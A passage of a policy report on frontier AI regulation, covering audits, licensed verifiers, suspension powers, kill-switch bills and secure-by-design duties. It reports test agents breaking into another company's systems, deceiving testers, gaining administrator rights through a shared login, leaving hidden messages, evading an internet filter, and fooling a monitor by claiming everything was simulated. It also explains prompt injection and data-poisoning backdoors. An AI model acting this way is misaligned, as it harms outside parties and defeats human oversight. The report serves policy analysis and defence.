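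Several mistakes in the set-up contributed to the attacks. Some instructions wrongly led agents to think that no permitted solution existed. According to OpenAI, the instructions named systems that were off limits but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Nobody had set up dedicated live monitoring of the runs, so the institute learned of the attack from a general security alarm. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. His criticism of the set-up is fair, although UK AISI says the agents' deception went further than it had expected.

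So far, most of the new rules for testers come from the testers and developers themselves. UK AISI will require staff to justify internet access for each test, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It has also installed monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI promised to review its procedures after Irregular also reported a model exceeding the limits of a test.

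These measures need testing as well. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case, because the model's reasoning included firm claims that everything was simulated. When given the actions without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Isolation is a more dependable protection. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the router error there affected the accuracy of the result but put no outsider at risk.

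### What a law can ask a test to establish

A test before release can show that a model has a dangerous ability under stated conditions. This is a reasonable basis for requiring stronger safeguards, since a model that can break into a protected network needs them even if it would rarely try. A failed attempt shows only that particular testers, with a particular budget and level of access, could not get the model to do the task. A law can require testers to report those conditions with the score, including which safeguards were on and how they counted refusals and cheating.

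A law can require testers of a system's behaviour to report its failure rate in defined situations, along with the number of runs and the upper limit those runs support. It can also require them to include situations from past incidents, which would give mandatory incident reports a practical use. UK AISI warns that this method does not find new kinds of failure, a problem it calls "an urgent and open technical question".

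A law should also protect testers' freedom to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block publication of conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could limit a developer's veto to trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

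No test before release can show that a model will behave safely in every later use. Similarly, a drug trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar case for AI. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorization periodically. Under Gottheimer's bill, a danger that emerged in an unchanged model would not trigger a second review.

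## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

Lawmakers want outsiders to review the companies that build AI models, in addition to having the models tested. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, and an adequacy assessment judges whether the plan is good enough. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a compliance auditor would have started checking its conduct against the new policy, while an adequacy assessor would have had to judge whether the new policy still controlled the risks.

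People often use "audit" for checks of both compliance and adequacy, and for several other ways of examining AI systems that *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) surveys. For example, the CBS News article *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* is mainly about a provision on adequacy. In the FRONTIER Act itself, "audit" refers to compliance and "assessment" to adequacy.

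### Audits and assessments in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would require every large developer to have a compliance audit. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an adequacy assessment.

The compliance auditor would determine each year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its published framework. The auditor could see unredacted documents, question staff and inspect systems, and would have to explain any material deviation and evaluate the company's internal controls. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would need experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety, but would not need a licence.

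Only a licensed independent verification organization, or IVO, could carry out an adequacy assessment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. According to the bill's text on Representative Trahan's House website, an applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, the qualifications of its staff, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

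An assessment would then work as follows:

1. The developer hires an IVO and gives it unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. The developer may set narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO must report any material limits on its access.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a signed report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It identifies weaknesses and recommends changes.
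3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the Under Secretary the main findings, with the IVO's opinion of its response.
5. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO files a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

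The IVO would have to decide whether the developer's safeguards make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model passes if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* its cost. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could then pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Most people would probably be surprised that a safety law would allow this. Safety engineers would also have to forecast economic benefits and estimate a probability that test results often cannot determine precisely. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments.

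Because the assessments cover a developer's internal use of its models, an IVO could have examined the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's framework had not promised live monitoring of such tests, a compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong, but an IVO could still have called the lack of monitoring a weakness. However, an IVO looks for catastrophic risks, and before July it might not have seen a poorly isolated test server as one. After the break-in, the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment.

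The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. These rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the latter case, it could keep the licence only by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. That gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO that was merely careless would rarely have to pay damages.

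The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. It would also recommend ways to protect that independence, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the California and New York laws on which Illinois modelled the rest of the act have no equivalent requirement. SB 315's rules on fees, financial interests and the contents of the audit report closely match those for compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act.

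Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which also covers model reports and false statements. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether a framework is adequate. The developer's duty to publish a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started promptly would have little conduct under the Illinois rule to examine. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but may redact it, and must send the state only the redacted copy. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

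California instead regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) with expertise in AI risk. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under the law, the designation criteria are not a state endorsement of any model. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions would have given developers of certified models more legal protection.

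The other law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarizes, will create a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling a covered audit, which is one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. People will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove offenders from the register. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon afterwards.

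| Rule | What the reviewer judges | Must developers hire one? | Approval of the reviewer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yes, large developers, every year | None | Within a year of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Adequacy of safeguards against catastrophic risk | Yes, very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Federal licence | Within a year of the first IVO licence |
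| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and reports | Yes, large developers, every year | None | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system or model | No | Optional state designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No | Compulsory registration | January 2029 |

Anthropic's draft bill also relies on outside evaluators. Its 72-hour limit for reporting an imminent risk is the same as the FRONTIER Act's limit for IVOs.

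### Why use private verifiers?

Supporters think private verifiers would attract better staff than a government agency. A firm that charges AI companies for its work can match their salaries more easily than CAISI can. An IVO could also subcontract work on a biological or cyber risk to specialists. But private testers lack security clearances, which limits their access to secrets. This is one of Representative Gottheimer's objections to relying on them, and it matters most for weapons.

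A second expected advantage is speed, since a private firm can change its methods without waiting for an agency to write a new regulation. But the FRONTIER Act would start slowly. If the Under Secretary took 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO at once, developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report might come six months later. That is about two years, and a test designed to be very hard for AI models can become too easy within months.

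Supporters also hope that verifiers will compete to do better work. Whether they do depends on who chooses the verifier. A developer choosing its own may want one that finds every fault, particularly if it fears a disaster or wants to reassure customers, but it may also want one that is cheap, quick and easy to please.

### What other industries show

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported their pollution to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

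The researchers assigned auditors at random to the plants in the treatment group, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The trial is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report. It changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A lenient verifier of safety plans might also be harder to catch than a lenient pollution auditor, because two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about a plan, while a second team can re-measure the dust from a chimney. None of the American measures provides for random assignment or central payment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could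 order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is similar to re-measuring the dust.

Credit rating agencies are a less encouraging precedent for competition. Companies usually choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how corporate bond ratings changed as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share. They found that the two established agencies issued higher ratings and that their ratings became worse at predicting default. Competition appears to have made the agencies more generous to the companies that paid them.

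A reviewer who depends on the company for a job is in a still weaker position. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out many certification checks on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the respondents who did this work perceived possible "undue pressure", a House committee reported after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The FRONTIER Act avoids this arrangement because IVO staff would not work for the developer, but IVOs would still face pressure from wanting clients to renew their contracts.

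Selling other services to the same client makes that pressure worse. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on LessWrong, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which both audited the energy company Enron and consulted for it. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

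AI assessors may face the same temptation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, lists "supplementation" as one use of outside assessors, in which they add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. This work is useful, but an IVO that did it for a client would later judge safeguards it had helped to test. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Under Secretary to decide whether an IVO may do both.

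Private certification has worked elsewhere. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical products for American manufacturers since 1894, with early backing from fire insurers, who lost money when products caught fire. AI verifiers would face similar pressure to be strict if insurers or large customers relied on their reports and stopped trusting lenient verifiers.

### Few auditors and few clients

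Auditors are in short supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the market for checking AI systems as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois's start date gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. In Europe, the think tank interface has called for grants and competitions to create enough assessors.

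AI auditing also lacks common standards. When California legislators considered an earlier draft of AB 1405, the state's Chamber of Commerce called it premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. The chamber warned that a register without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses already rely on. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, which partly supports the chamber's argument. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by requiring the state to identify existing standards before it designates any IVOs, but its criteria will cover IVOs and not every registered auditor.

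Independence and expertise are also hard to find in the same organization. People who understand frontier models have often worked for a developer, and evaluators need developers' cooperation. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether support such as the credits METR accepted from OpenAI disqualifies an applicant. Some groups depend less on developers. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, a writer for Redwood Research said that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten the group's existence. An IVO, by contrast, would need a developer to hire it.

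The shortage of clients may be as serious as the shortage of auditors. Only a few companies could meet the very large threshold. An IVO with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left, and an unhappy client could move to any other licensed IVO. The Under Secretary could reduce this threat by requiring developers to explain a change of verifier, or by assigning verifiers as the Gujarat researchers did, if Congress allowed it.

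Some critics expect the rules to benefit large developers at the expense of smaller rivals. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned of "regulatory moats" and of companies influencing their assessors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's thresholds make a moat less likely, because even its compliance audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. The danger is greater when large developers help write standards that smaller companies must later meet. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Established developers might also fill the few IVOs' schedules, and a newcomer that grew into the very large tier could have only 90 days to find one with room.

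### Support, and what follows a bad report

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supports the third-party reviews in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News describes this as the first time OpenAI has backed a federal mandate of this kind, and notes that the company has not endorsed the whole bill. The endorsement is substantive because the reviewers would judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, but the bill would also let OpenAI choose its reviewers.

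California's SB 813 came from the advocacy group Fathom, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that AI models need more oversight as the public learns of the risks they could pose, CIO Dive reports.

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment on conditions, and in September it published eight factors it considers necessary for this to work. It worries that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. It also cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which it thinks was too narrow to change much of what employers do. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide for themselves whether their software was covered. The FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds would leave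 developers less room to make that decision themselves.

Miranda Bogen, the center's chief technologist and a former head of responsible-AI strategy at Meta, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO access, ignoring its report or misrepresenting its findings. The penalty clause does not cover a developer that replies on time but doesn't make the recommended changes, although the Under Secretary's regulations could address when corrective action is mandatory. Unless the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could keep using and selling the model without fixing the weakness.

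## Powers to delay, restrict or shut down a model

A failed test or a critical audit protects people only if someone is required to act on it. Most of the rules described so far let the developer decide whether to act. A few proposals would let an official or a judge stop a model.

Proposals to delay, restrict or shut down a model rely on three powers. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it. Under an emergency order, the developer may go ahead until an official tells it to stop. A shutdown duty requires a company to keep a working means of turning a model off, even if no official ever orders a shutdown. The choice between licensing and emergency orders matters most when officials are slow or unsure, because until they decide, a model stays off the market under licensing but stays in use if they have only emergency powers.

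### Approval before release

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Mitt Romney and four colleagues, was an early American version of this idea. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have run an evaluation designed by the office. The evaluation would have measured how much a model increased a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat.

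The head of the office could then have reviewed the results for up to 90 days and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. This was a veto rather than a licence, because the office could choose not to review a model. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. Among current bills, Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to this proposal, but a developer could release a model once the review deadline passed, even if officials had not finished reviewing it.

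### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, published on Representative Trahan's House website, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger left no time.

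The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days, but could be renewed on new findings. The developer would have to wait for a final order before challenging it in the federal district court in Washington, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

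The bill's trigger is looser than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests, because the bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending" one. The risk must already exist or be about to arise, but the disaster itself need not be near. Read literally, the definition could cover a model that might foreseeably help someone build a weapon years from now. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, well short of proof.

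A developer that defied an order could face a fine of $10 million a day, which large companies could afford for a long time. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would cover the fine for 22 years. The bill's criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

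Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model's release or use only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds but covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

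The rest of the draft combines duties found in other bills. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. The June framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, Baker Botts explains. The framework also proposed fines tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

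Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, but a withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may negotiate with the developer first, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. A developer that ignores a demand risks a fine, and it can challenge the decision in the EU courts. These powers concern models on the European market, so they would be poorly suited to stopping a dangerous test inside an American laboratory.

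### A duty to keep an off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack.

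The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

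The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would count if a model:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

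Only the last of these requires any harm. The bill sets no standard of proof. It excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, because models under test often conceal things or pursue the wrong goal.

Because of that exclusion, the bill probably would not have applied to the July break-in, which began as a benchmark run. The research model behind most of the attack also fell outside the bill because OpenAI did not offer it to customers. OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time, but for more than a week nobody there realized that the agents were attacking another company. A shutdown duty therefore depends on developers monitoring their models well enough to notice when a shutdown is needed.

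### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They could also stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that officials would have to follow a clear procedure.

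These powers go well beyond those in Anthropic's own draft bill, reported less than four weeks earlier, which has a narrower trigger and requires a judge. Amodei leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency and proposes none himself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's policy framework for a similar weakness, arguing that the measurement methods and thresholds on which everything else depends are its least developed part.

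Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement without human involvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models. Researchers would study the model during that time, and the agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, which could make the rule hard to enforce. For example, a model that helps engineers find faults in training may also help them train a stronger successor. Someone inside the company would have to check how staff were using the model.

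| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Insufficiently reduced weapons or cyber risk to national security | Under Secretary of Commerce | Determination after a review of up to 90 days | Second review, or the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Secretary, then federal district court |
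| Anthropic draft | Near-term risk on the same scale, from three named causes | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not given in the summary | Not given in the summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None specified | Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | An evaluation, for measures to reduce a risk | EU courts |
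| Amodei's proposals | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safeguards | Regulator | Left to the agency | Not specified |

### Why officials might need these powers

Fines and damages work best when money can repair the harm, but nobody can take back a pathogen that has spread or model weights that a thief has copied. A mistaken delay also does harm, but the developer can usually release the model later. Officials therefore have good reason to act on incomplete evidence, provided they can recognize a real danger. The case for holding back a model is stronger when it has shown a dangerous ability in testing than when officials merely know little about it.

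Competition is another reason to impose a legal duty. Such a duty would bind every frontier developer at once, so a careful company would lose less ground to its domestic rivals by stopping. Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, according to Infocom. In February his own company, Anthropic, dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards.

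### Error, politics and the costs of delay

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator becomes a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker, also reports his charge that the rules would let established companies keep new competitors out of the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that Anthropic would face accusations of trying to lock in its dominance.

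The fear of political misuse has some basis, since an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer. The FRONTIER Act responds by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still restrict a model by giving a different reason. The bill also lets the Secretary who issued an order decide the first challenge to it. Anthropic's draft offers more protection because an independent judge decides before the model is stopped. That would take longer, although American judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is ready.

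Officials may also act too late. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, when most other countries had already done so. With AI, the government may not know of the danger. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the July attack until 20 July. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, its report could have arrived on 23 July, long after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. An order could still have stopped similar tests from resuming.

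Delaying a model also affects security teams, who use AI to find and repair flaws. If attackers already have a comparable model, suspending one mainly weakens the defenders. A shutdown would also interrupt businesses that have built the model into their work, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. The FRONTIER Act would allow narrower orders limited to particular users, purposes or means of access. An official could stop public access to a model's hacking abilities while hospitals and vetted security teams continued to use the model.

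Foreign developers would not have to stop. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, which would use up most of a six-month lead. But the order would apply to only one developer, and other American companies could continue. A rule that delayed all of them would reduce the national lead more. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He finds adjusting the speed of development more promising but says nobody knows how to do it.

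None of these powers can recall weights that a developer has already published. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model. To control these models, the government would have to act before release, which is the best argument for licensing over emergency orders. Licensing would still not stop weights from being published abroad.

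### Do companies already stop themselves?

Developers have held models back without a legal order. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision probably cost the company revenue. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the standard and made the decision itself, and outsiders could not check how often the model had exceeded its limits or what the company did with it afterwards. By 1 December, UK AISI was reporting results for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

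The training pauses are harder to assess. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run, which began on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said that, for its most capable models, it would pause all other training, testing and use involving software tools until it was confident in additional safeguards.

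No outside body had to agree that the safeguards were ready in either August or September. Even the reason for the second pause is unclear to outsiders. The Press Trust of India linked it to the events of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government sites.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks in the summer. In November Amodei announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News. The company's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement.

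At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which gave outsiders some idea of the pace Anthropic was trying to slow. But Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its security is good enough to resume.

These decisions show that companies sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop when they should, because OpenAI's main pauses followed failures and the companies judged for themselves when to restart. Other companies may not stop at all. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic's own standards are far too low and that it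 encourages others to race by competing at the frontier. A law could require a company to publish its conditions for restarting and have an outsider confirm that it has met them, even if pausing remained voluntary.

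## Secure-by-design duties

Secure-by-design is the principle that a product's maker, not its user, must build in security from the start. For example, a company follows the principle if it gives every home router its own password, but not if it ships them all with the password "admin" and tells buyers to change it. A secure-by-design duty for AI governs how a company builds and guards a model, whereas a test measures how the finished model performs. A developer whose model passed every test could still break such a duty by keeping a copy of the weights on an employee's laptop.

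For AI, the duty can cover products such as chatbots and coding agents. It can also cover the developer's own infrastructure, meaning the data centres and networks where it stores weights, trains models and tests agents. Most existing rules concern products, but the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's infrastructure.

### How attackers exploit AI products

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. When a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, the email's sender may get a chance to command the assistant. The agent hijacking that CAISI used against ChatGPT agent is a form of prompt injection.

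Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and has to infer which parts are commands, whereas database software can keep the two separate. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can SQL injection, a similar attack on databases.

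Published defences have often been weaker than they looked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Even a low success rate can mislead, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

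A developer can limit what an attacker achieves with a successful prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, and the other reads outside material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then checks where each piece of information may go. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. An attacker could still make it produce a misleading summary, but making it send private files to a stranger would be much harder.

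Attackers can also poison training data by planting harmful examples where a developer is likely to collect them. Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in October 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, regardless of the model's size. The trigger only made the model write gibberish, and the largest model they tested was far smaller than a frontier model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires them to document where they obtained public data and how they used it, and recommends recording the source and date of each item. These records help a developer check whether its data includes a page reported as poisoned, but they do not stop an attack.

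Excessive permissions make any of these attacks worse. An assistant that only needs to read a calendar should not be able to delete files. The standard therefore requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each permission.

OpenAI's test set-up was less strict. Many of its research workloads shared one login for Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages. OpenAI reports that agents used this login to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and that in June they used the same login and exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights. Stricter permissions would have made this harder but might not have been enough. After OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, agents found another way to leave messages on the server.

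### Codes and laws for AI products

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal (DSIT, 2025). DSIT, the British technology ministry, developed it with the National Cyber Security Centre and published it in January 2025. The code draws on earlier work, including guidelines that Britain, the United States and other governments issued jointly in 2023. DSIT reported that 80 per cent of the 123 respondents to its consultation on a draft supported its approach. Most responses came from organizations, including industry associations, which may find a voluntary code easier to support than a binding one.

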